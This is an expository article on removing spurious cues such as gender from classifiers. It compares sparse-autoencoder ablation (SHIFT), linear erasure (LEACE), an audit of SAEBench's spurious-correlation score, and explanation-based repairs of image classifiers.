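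| Measure | Restricted SAE | Normal SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of probes on latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a thing without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test, for example, might change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the city's language. Of the three tests, this one is closest to removing a cue because it changes the model's computation and checks for side effects.

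However, "a little" still gave the directions considerable freedom. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever concept training moves it towards. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the fact-changing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs, so learned directions seem to help with editing. They may not help with probing, since completely fixed directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a normal SAE.

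In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so SAEs may miss a rare cue. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their restricted SAEs would make a good control for SHIFT. If ablating the "gender" latents of a restricted SAE repaired the classifier as well as ablating those of a normal SAE, the repair would depend little on the concepts a normal SAE learns.

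### Erasing a direction

The other use of a probe is to find the cue so that one can remove it. If *w* holds the weights of a probe that detects gender, one can subtract from each activation *x* the part that lies along *w*:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now gives everyone the same score. A new probe can often still detect gender because other directions also carry some of the information. Iterative nullspace projection, the method in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction, and repeats.

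Later work found that removing a single direction is enough to hide a cue from linear probes. This direction is δ, the difference between the average activations for the cue's two values. Removing it makes the two averages equal, which is exactly the condition under which a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports experiments in which removing δ hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of the iterative method, and changed the rest of the representation less.

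*LEACE* (2023) gives the edit that makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. With μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together, the formula for a cue with two values is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction measures how much of the cue an activation contains along the direction Σ⁻¹δ, and the formula subtracts that much of δ, a different direction. The best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues added a direction to make a model write about a concept. The difference between averages scored 0.239 out of 2 and the linear probe's weights scored 0.098, although the two were equally good detectors.

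Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. On a balanced set, the averages for women and men are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Erasing the difference between these averages sets the second number to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

Removing gender also weakens the profession signal if the model represents gender along a direction that overlaps with profession, such as (0.6, 0.8). Simple projection then turns the profession direction (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. Nurses and professors are now 20% closer together, so random variation causes more mistakes. The remaining length equals the sine of the angle between the two original directions, so it falls to zero when they coincide. LEACE would rescale what is left, but it removes the same direction, so a linear classifier retrained afterwards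 would have the same information.

An SAE could in principle do better here. If a latent's strength depends only on gender, ablating it subtracts only the gender part and leaves profession intact, however much the gender and profession directions overlap. Real latents may not meet this condition.

### When the cue and the label are correlated

A bigger problem arises when gender and profession go together in the data used for the erasure. Return to the example in which each has its own number, and suppose there are equally many nurses and professors, with women making up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the professors. The average woman is now at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1). Erasing the difference leaves one usable score, the first number minus 0.6 times the second:

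| Group | Profession score before | Score after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female professors | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male professors | −1 | −0.4 |

Women and men now both average zero, as intended, but gender still changes the score by 1.2 within each profession. The erasure has overcorrected, and the two common groups, female nurses and male professors, are closest to the cut-off and easiest to misclassify. *LEACE* also includes a version that uses each person's recorded gender when editing their activation, but it gives the same four scores here.

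He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an erasure has made women and men equal on average within each profession. Let m₁ be the average activation of nurses, m₀ that of professors, and β the difference between the share of women who are nurses and the share of men who are. Then

$$\text{average for women} - \text{average for men} = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

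If β isn't zero, the overall averages can be equal only if nurses and professors also have the same average, and then a linear classifier can't tell them apart.

The goal in removing a spurious cue is equality within each profession. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that aims for this by removing the differences within each class. In the example, this restores the scores to 1 and −1. The method requires labels for gender and profession, and examples from all four groups. They tested it as a way to protect privacy in shared image data and did not measure worst-group accuracy. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE.

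On the ambiguous set, β is 1 and the erasure fails completely. The remaining score, the first number minus the second, is zero for every female nurse and every male professor, so removing gender also removes everything a linear classifier could learn from the training data. Someone with only this set would have to learn the gender direction from other text, and it might not carry over. SHIFT can still separate the two concepts if the SAE has separate latents for them.

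### Ablation against erasure and other baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues cite two experiments that compared intervening on SAE latents with simpler methods. In one, ablating latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. In the other, fixing latents at chosen values was worse than the baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Smith and colleagues consider the first case somewhat contrived, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

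Even among latents, the ones that detect a cue aren't always the best ones to remove. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* compared ablating latents that correlate with a demographic group to ablating latents that have a large estimated effect on the model's answer. Ablating the high-effect latents reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions. For stereotypes about education, ablating the correlated latents worked better, and ablating the high-effect ones made the bias worse.

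No published study seems to have compared LEACE with SHIFT on the biographies. Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose latents and neurons, but didn't try erasing a gender direction. Their main baseline, concept bottleneck probing, doesn't erase anything either. The experiment would take little work, because *Bias in Bios* already records each person's gender and covers 26 other occupations. One could compute the gender direction from equal numbers of men and women in each of those occupations, so that gender and occupation are unrelated, then erase it before training on the male professors and female nurses.

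## Can the spurious correlation removal score in SAEBench be trusted?

People who design a new SAE need a way to tell whether it separates concepts, such as gender and profession, better than older designs do. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test for this by automating the work a person does in it. The score, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), became one of the eight measures in SAEBench the following year.

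### From a repair to a score

Like SHIFT, the test starts by training a linear probe on an ambiguous set. The probe has to learn something about both gender and profession, or there is nothing to repair. On a balanced set, its profession and gender accuracies can average at most 75%, because no prediction about a male nurse or a female professor can match both labels.

Whether the probe relies more on profession or gender depends on how it is trained. With a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the probe's gender accuracy was under 55%, barely better than guessing, so they cut the batch size to 16. Even then, the Gemma probe was 86% accurate on profession and 64% on gender, while the Pythia-70M probe was 72% accurate on profession and 77% on gender. They therefore reversed the task for Gemma, ablating profession latents to improve the probe's gender accuracy.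 The best SAE raised gender accuracy to 83% and lowered profession accuracy to 65%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but a useful repair would reduce the probe's reliance on gender.

Karvonen and colleagues next ranked the latents with the single-SAE attribution formula, (d · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg), and tried two ways of choosing which ones to ablate.

The first imitates SHIFT. It takes the *N* latents with the largest effects on the biased probe, in either direction, and has a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how related each latent is to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The model bases its ratings on the five passages that most activate the latent and the five tokens that the latent most promotes. The method then ablates the latents rated as unrelated to the task.

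To check these ratings, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the instructions where their labels differed from the model's. Cohen's κ was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of latents. That is mediocre, and it may overstate the model's accuracy, since the same 60 examples seem to have guided the adjustments.

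The second way trains another probe to predict the cue itself and ablates the *N* latents with the largest effects on that probe, without a language model judging the latents. Scores with and without the language model's judgements correlated at 0.81, so Karvonen and colleagues dropped the language model for SAEBench, citing its cost and possible biases.

This made the test quicker but removed the step that lets SHIFT work without labels for the cue. A gender probe needs gender labels and data in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. On the ambiguous set, the gender probe would be the same as the profession probe. SCR in its current form therefore automates what Marks and colleagues called the feature skyline, rather than SHIFT.

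The last step sets the chosen latents to zero, measures the original probe's accuracy on the balanced set, and calculates

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means the ablation did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it raised accuracy to A_oracle.

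The accuracies that Marks and colleagues published for SHIFT fit this formula. On Pythia, SHIFT scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and on Gemma-2-2B it scores (76.0 − 67.7)/(95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30. The same calculation works for the other methods in that experiment:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.82 |
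| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | −0.10 |

SCR never retrains the probe, so the first row is the relevant one for SAEs. A low score can therefore mean that the probe's cut-off no longer fits, as with SHIFT on Gemma, even when the SAE has isolated the cue well. The formula also uses average accuracy on the balanced set, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the worst group.

Karvonen and colleagues average the score over eight pairs of classes, four of occupations from *Bias in Bios* and four of product categories from Amazon reviews. They calculate SCR for several values of *N* between 5 and 500 and use *N* = 20 for their main results because a person could still read that many latents.

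A companion score, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), doesn't require correlated labels, so it works on any text dataset with several classes. SAEBench trains one probe per class, ablates the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much that probe's accuracy drops beyond the average drop in the others. For example, if ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and that of the four other profession probes by 2 points each (invented numbers), the score for dentists is 0.23. A high TPP means that each class has its own latents.

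### What SAEBench found

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a range of sparsity levels.

The Matryoshka SAE stood out among the designs. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using its whole dictionary, while a Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct them using only the first few thousand latents, then a larger set that includes those, and so on. This encourages the early latents to represent broad concepts and leaves details to the later ones. On Gemma, with the usual number of latents active at once (roughly 40 to 200), Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, including SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put their lead on SCR at 30% to 40%, even though they reconstruct activations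 slightly less accurately than some other designs.

Matryoshka SAEs also generally improved on SCR as the dictionary grew, while most other designs got worse. For most designs, the decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues ablated more latents, which suggests it was not only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts. For example, one latent for women might become separate latents for "she", mothers and actresses, so 20 latents would cover less of what the model represents about gender.

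The Matryoshka advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work, and they base their conclusions on Gemma. They may be right, but the SCR result then depends on one layer of one model.

TPP scores were best for SAEs with more than 400 latents active at once, whereas SCR, which is meant to measure something similar, usually gave the best scores between 20 and 200. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights even got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model, though the finished model's SAEs scored clearly higher on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, since probes on a random model are less accurate to begin with.

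### Ordinary repairs are missing from the scale

SCR ranks SAEs against each other, so a high score is no evidence that ablating latents works better than group DRO, word deletion or any other repair. Karvonen and colleagues write that baselines do better than SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, but they don't list those tasks. They give only one figure, a score of 0.87 for an intervention trained for the purpose on the fact-changing test with Paris and Japan. Chanin later measured a score of 0.71 for a Gemma SAE on the same test.

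For SCR, SAEBench describes only one alternative to an SAE, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and the test treats each direction as a latent. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 of them, nearly all active on every token. PCA is a weak baseline because it doesn't look for directions that match a concept. A stronger baseline would use the gender labels directly, for example by erasing a gender direction with LEACE. The SCR formula needs only three accuracies, so anyone could score such a method on the same scale.

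In a sense, the score already compares ablation with a conventional repair, because its oracle is a probe trained on unbiased data. Anyone with labelled examples from every group can train that probe, which scores about 1 by definition. Ablating 10 to 500 latents in the two Gemma SAEs that Chanin tested scored between 0.17 and 0.41, so ablation recovered less than half of the improvement that training on unbiased data would give. Ablation could still be useful to someone who has gender labels for some texts but no profession labels for them, because that person can choose the latents but can't train the oracle.

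### How much does the score vary by chance?

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its measures in 2026 using three kinds of test. He recommended that people stop using SCR and TPP.

The first test was for noise. Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. These are some of the results for a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents:

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable gap |
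| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes on 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that is significant at the 95% level. It is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiplier is larger than the textbook 2.77 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

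Noise is the mildest of the three problems for SCR. At *N* = 20 it was 3.2%, far smaller than a lead of 30% to 40%. Scoring an SAE takes about six minutes, so it is also practical to average several runs.

Rerunning the evaluation doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs of the SAE, though. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. At *N* = 20, design accounted for 15% of the variation in SCR, the training seed for 68%, and fluctuation during training for the rest. At *N* = 10, a different design won with each seed, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random. If a paper trains one SAE of each kind and reports a small gain in SCR, the gain is probably due to the seed.

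SCR is better at separating SAEs that differ a lot. Chanin compared Matryoshka SAEs with a standard design, each at two sparsity levels. The spread between SAEs was 3.5 to 3.9 times the fluctuation within each training run for *N* up to 20, but only about 1.5 times for *N* of 50 or more.

### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, so a good measure of its quality should rise. Chanin trained those four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points along the way. At *N* = 10, SCR fell for both SAEs of the standard design, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the period he measured, the steeper decline totaled about 0.09, three times the smallest reliable gap. SCR also fell for the Matryoshka SAEs when 50 or more latents were ablated. Reconstruction and results on the 113 probing tasks improved throughout.

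In the earlier 2024 experiments, by contrast, SCR rose during training on average, and SAEs reached 85% of their final score a tenth of the way through. But those runs stopped at 200 million tokens, and Chanin's trend lines leave out the first 100 million. The two results could both be right if the score climbs quickly at first and then slowly declines. In that case, the decline would imply only that a briefly trained SAE is better than one trained for longer, and Chanin's claim that it implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one would go too far.

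The decline at *N* = 10 might be real. Karvonen and colleagues found that longer training worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding wherever a more specific latent covers the case. For example, a "woman" latent might not activate on "actress". If longer training spreads gender over more latents in this way, removing ten of them removes less of the gender information, and SCR should fall. The audit can't distinguish this from a fault in the score, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma.

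### A perfect SAE in twelfth place

The third test avoids that difficulty by using artificial activations, built from 16,384 features that Chanin knew in advance. Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents matched the first 4,096 features and their strengths exactly.

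To measure the true quality of each SAE, he matched its latents to the real features and averaged the cosine similarities. Then he ran a synthetic version of SCR, in which one feature served as the task and another as the cue, and checked whether the better SAEs got the higher scores. In this table, +1 would mean that the score ranks the 35 trained SAEs in order of quality, and −1 that it ranks them in reverse:

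| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

At *N* = 10, SCR tracks quality fairly well among the trained SAEs, but 11 of the 35 still score higher than the perfect SAE. At *N* = 500, worse SAEs tend to get higher SCR scores. TPP instead tracks quality better at larger *N*, and does so reasonably well at 500. However, its correlation with quality is even higher (+0.71) when the test uses features that the SAEs have no latents for, so it is probably measuring something else.

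Chanin doesn't explain why a perfect SAE should lose, but a small example suggests one reason. Suppose a probe predicts "nurse" when its score is above zero. It adds 2 to the score if the "nurse" latent is active, adds 3 if the "female" latent is active, and subtracts 2.5, which puts the cut-off halfway between a female nurse and a male professor. The SAE is perfect, so ablating "female" removes only gender.

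| Person | Before ablation | "Female" set to zero | "Female" set to its mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Male professor | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

Before the ablation, the probe classifies two of the four people correctly. After it, gender no longer affects the probe's scores, but the probe classifies everyone as a professor and still gets two right. The perfect SAE therefore has an SCR of zero. Setting the latent to its mean of 0.5 instead would let the probe get all four right, and so would refitting the cut-off.

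The problem arises when the cue is either present or absent, as in Chanin's artificial data. If a separate latent for men pushed the score towards "professor", zeroing both latents would keep the scores centred. A less accurate SAE also removes other information, which can by chance move the scores back to the right side of the cut-off. SHIFT without retraining made similarly lopsided errors on Gemma.

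*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that zero-ablation may favour TopK SAEs, in which a strength of zero clearly means the concept is absent. In other designs, zero may not be neutral.

A different mechanism probably explains the reversal at large *N*. A perfect SAE represents the cue with one latent, so with *N* = 500 the other 499 ablations can only do harm. If the latent for the task is among them, ablating it removes all the information the probe uses for the task. A poor SAE spreads the task over many latents, so the ablation is likely to leave some of them intact. There are signs of this in real SAEs too, as the SCR of a Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents rose to 0.41 with 50 latents ablated and fell to 0.30 with 500.

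*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that discusses the audit, notes that the perfect SAE contains only a quarter of the true features. The rest are in its error term, which the ablation doesn't change. The cue always has a latent in this test, but a rarer feature that is active only when the cue is present may not have one. The probe could then learn the cue from that feature. A trained SAE may blend the cue and the rarer feature into one latent, so that ablating it removes both.

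### How far the audit reaches

These explanations point to fixable faults. The audit also contains evidence that SCR measures something worthwhile. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE's latents, so that each was active at the right times but had the wrong direction, SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. Results on the 113-task probes didn't change, because the probes use only the latents' strengths. Editing a classifier requires the right directions, and of the six measures only SCR, TPP and the fact-changing test detected the error.

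Chanin's argument against SCR is strongest for large *N*, where SAEBench had already reported that its rankings break down. He treats *N* = 10 as the standard setting, but SAEBench's main results use *N* = 20. On the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality was still positive at *N* = 20 but negative (−0.31) at *N* = 50.

He also argues that SCR is fragile because its correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on three variants of the artificial data. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one random seed. With five items, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, so a wide range is not surprising. Probe settings also affect the correlation. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered it from +0.79 to +0.54 in a test that also included the perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones.

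Chanin acknowledges other limits. The long training runs used one seed per SAE, all the training tests used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the artificial data may not resemble a real language model. In the artificial version, the cue is a single feature or either of two, but gender in a biography probably involves many more, so ablating 50 latents may be less excessive there.

As of December 2026, SAEBench's other authors don't seem to have published a reply. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts that the audit weakens comparisons based on SCR and TPP, but points out that the case for Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend on those scores. Matryoshka SAEs also do well on feature absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on a fact-changing score that passed the audit.

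### Papers that still use it

SCR remains in use. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, May 2026) proposes a constraint that ties the direction an SAE latent detects to the direction it writes, and uses SCR to show that the resulting latents are useful for more than reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the new SAEs beat the standard ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard SAEs were slightly ahead with up to about 110 latents active, and the new ones led by a growing margin beyond that. Given Chanin's results, the standard SAEs' small lead on Gemma could easily be noise, and even the larger leads need several training seeds to be convincing.

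*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports a result that illustrates the problem. In one of its set-ups on Pythia-160M, an SAE trained on a budget of 5 million had an SCR of 0.099, and one trained on hundreds of millions had 0.100. The score alone can't show whether the extra data didn't help to separate concepts or whether it did and SCR failed to measure the improvement.

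Papers also disagree about what SCR is. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) explains it with an example in which the classifier is retrained after the gender latents are ablated. SAEBench doesn't retrain the classifier, and in SHIFT's Gemma figures retraining alone accounts for 0.70.

Refitting the probe after ablation would be a sensible change to the benchmark. It would remove the cut-off problem and bring SCR closer to the version of SHIFT that works best. Rerunning Chanin's artificial test with this change would show whether the perfect SAE then ranks first. Including LEACE and word deletion in the same runs would show, for the first time, how much of the score requires an SAE.

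## Which repairs do best on image classifiers?

Researchers have compared repairs more directly on image classifiers than on text. Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) against three repairs that start from an explanation of what the network has learned. The explanation-based repairs did better on average, but the best of them adds training images rather than removing features, and none uses an SAE.

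### Eight images per rare group

Delzer and Bender wanted to imitate a medical project that has few images and a very strong spurious cue. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque an added watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
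| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Which hospital's stain colours the slide |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two 1,000-image versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have the cue value that goes with that class. In the asymmetric version, the cue is split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each rare group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The rarest group in Waterbirds, by comparison, has 56 training images. Follicles was too small to resample, so they used all 1,507 of its images, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

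This gives nine settings. For each, Delzer and Bender trained a small image network, ResNet-18, from scratch in the ordinary way, then applied every repair to that same network. Before any repair, worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% on asymmetric Smiling to 48.1% on Follicles.

### Projecting out a direction, or penalising it

P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation) removes a cue much as linear erasure does in text models. It first estimates which direction in the network's activations represents the cue. The version that usually worked best takes the difference between the average activations of images with and without the cue, using images from only one class. Mixing classes would let differences between them affect the estimate.

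The method then gives every image the same amount of the cue:

$$x' = x - \big(v \cdot (x - z)\big)\,v$$

Here *v* is the cue direction, scaled to length one, and *z* is the average activation of images without the cue. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), *z* is (1, 0) and an image has the activation (2, 3). The image has 3.6 units of the cue and the average cue-free image has 0.6, so the method subtracts 3 units of *v*, which leaves (0.2, 0.6). Delzer and Bender then retrained the layers above the projection and kept the layers below it fixed, as in SHIFT, so that the cue couldn't reappear in a new direction.

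RR-ClArC (the RR stands for "right reason") uses the same direction but leaves the activations alone. It retrains the network with an extra penalty for being sensitive to the cue:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The expression in brackets measures how quickly the output *f* changes as the activation *a* moves in the cue direction. If the rest of the network is a linear classifier with weights (−1, 3), the output changes by −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 per unit of the cue, and the penalty is 3.24λ. Changing the weights to (−1, 0.75) reduces the penalty to zero, and the classifier can still use differences between the classes in other directions.

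Both methods need labels for the cue. In a symmetric dataset, one of the two averages that define the direction comes from just eight images.

### Adding images that fool the classifier

The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no cue labels. It looks for the classifier's mistakes by editing images, in four steps:

1. Train an image generator on the same biased images.
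2. Use it to change each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its prediction. Delzer and Bender made four such edits of every image.
3. Ask a teacher whether the edit really changed the class. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" because the mouth has changed, the edit is a fair one. If only the watermark has changed, the classifier was relying on the cue.
4. Add the edits that didn't change the class to the training data, with their original labels, and retrain the last layer.

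A face that isn't smiling but has a bold watermark is the kind of image that the biased training set lacks. CFKD is therefore closer to the edited-data repairs than to ablation. It uses interpretability to find edits that matter to this classifier.

### The scores

Delzer and Bender treat average group accuracy as their main measure, and they used it on the validation images to choose between versions of each repair except CFKD. For CFKD, which has no group labels, they used the share of edits that the teacher accepted as real changes of class. These are the average group accuracies on the test images in per cent, with the true group labels for every method except CFKD:

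| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
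| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and second in two. It was the only method to help much on CelebA Blond, where the cue is gender, a complex feature that eight images can hardly represent. The clearest exception was asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR did best, CFKD made no difference and RR-ClArC made the network slightly worse. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited tissue images but couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Group DRO and P-ClArC were the only methods that improved the average in every setting.

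The ranking changes if one looks at the worst group and separates the medical images from the rest. These are means of the paper's worst-group accuracies:

| Settings | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
| Six with squares or faces | 16.8 | 70.3 | 59.1 | 39.5 | 39.8 | 28.0 |
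| Three with medical images | 33.1 | 49.6 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 51.4 |

On the medical images, CFKD has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the five repairs and group DRO has the highest. Three settings from two datasets are too few to generalize from, and Delzer and Bender weren't selecting for worst-group accuracy. Still, they designed the study with medical applications in mind, and its medical results don't show that explanation-based repairs are better.

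### How much of this is luck?

When a rare group has two validation images, its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image therefore moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences in the table of scores. If a method has many settings to choose from, at least one is likely to get both images right by chance.

This happened to P-ClArC on Follicles, even though the groups there are larger. The version that did best on the validation set scored 76.6% on the test set, while one that differed only in how it calculated the cue direction would have scored 81.1%. The choice of layer caused similar trouble on asymmetric CelebA Blond, where validation accuracy was highest at the first layer and test accuracy at the sixth. RR-ClArC had even more settings to search, including penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes to these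 settings could alter the result drastically. Group DRO and DFR had few settings, which probably made them steadier.

Differences of several points between methods in a single setting may be mostly noise. Delzer and Bender repeated the repairs on symmetric Squares using inferred cue labels, which were wrong for only about three of the 1,000 images. Although the data had barely changed, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6% to 86.8%.

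The earlier paper *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reported the same group DRO scores as the later study for the symmetric datasets and Follicles, but different DFR scores. Its DFR scores were 71.9% on Camelyon17, compared with 63.2% in the later study, and 73.3% on Follicles, compared with 82.7%.

### When the group labels are guesses

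Few real datasets come with labels for the spurious cue. Delzer and Bender therefore reran the four methods that need these labels, using labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by how the network seems to classify them.

SpRAy first computes a relevance map for every image. It divides the network's output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image raised or lowered the score. SpRAy then clusters the maps by similarity. One cluster might contain faces that the network classified by the mouth, and another might contain faces it classified by the watermark. A person can inspect the clusters and use them to assign the cue labels.

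SpRAy worked well only on Squares, where the cue is simple and fills most of the image. On symmetric Smiling, it placed 30 of the unsmiling faces in the rare group, but only six belonged there. It produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubted that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

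They were able to test the repairs with SpRAy's labels in five of the nine settings. The mean average group accuracies for those five are:

| Labels | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| From SpRAy | 75.8 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |

CFKD, which uses neither kind of label, averages 85.0% in these settings, compared with 63.7% for the uncorrected networks. The drops, which look modest, exclude the four settings in which SpRAy failed and a user would have had no labels. Some individual results were also much worse than the averages. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair.

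Some of SpRAy's failures may have exposed real spurious cues that nobody had planned. On Camelyon17, it picked out slides with a black bar across part of the image, which occurred in only one class. On CelebA Blond, it tended to group the photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether these were real spurious cues.

### Was it a fair contest?

Unlike the other methods, CFKD had the help of an oracle, a teacher network trained on a version of the data in which all groups were the same size. The oracle judged four edits of each image, or about 4,000 edits per dataset of 1,000 images. Anyone who had such a network could use it as the classifier. Delzer and Bender meant it as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable for faces. But a pathologist would need a long time to judge 4,000 altered tissue images and might not agree with the oracle.

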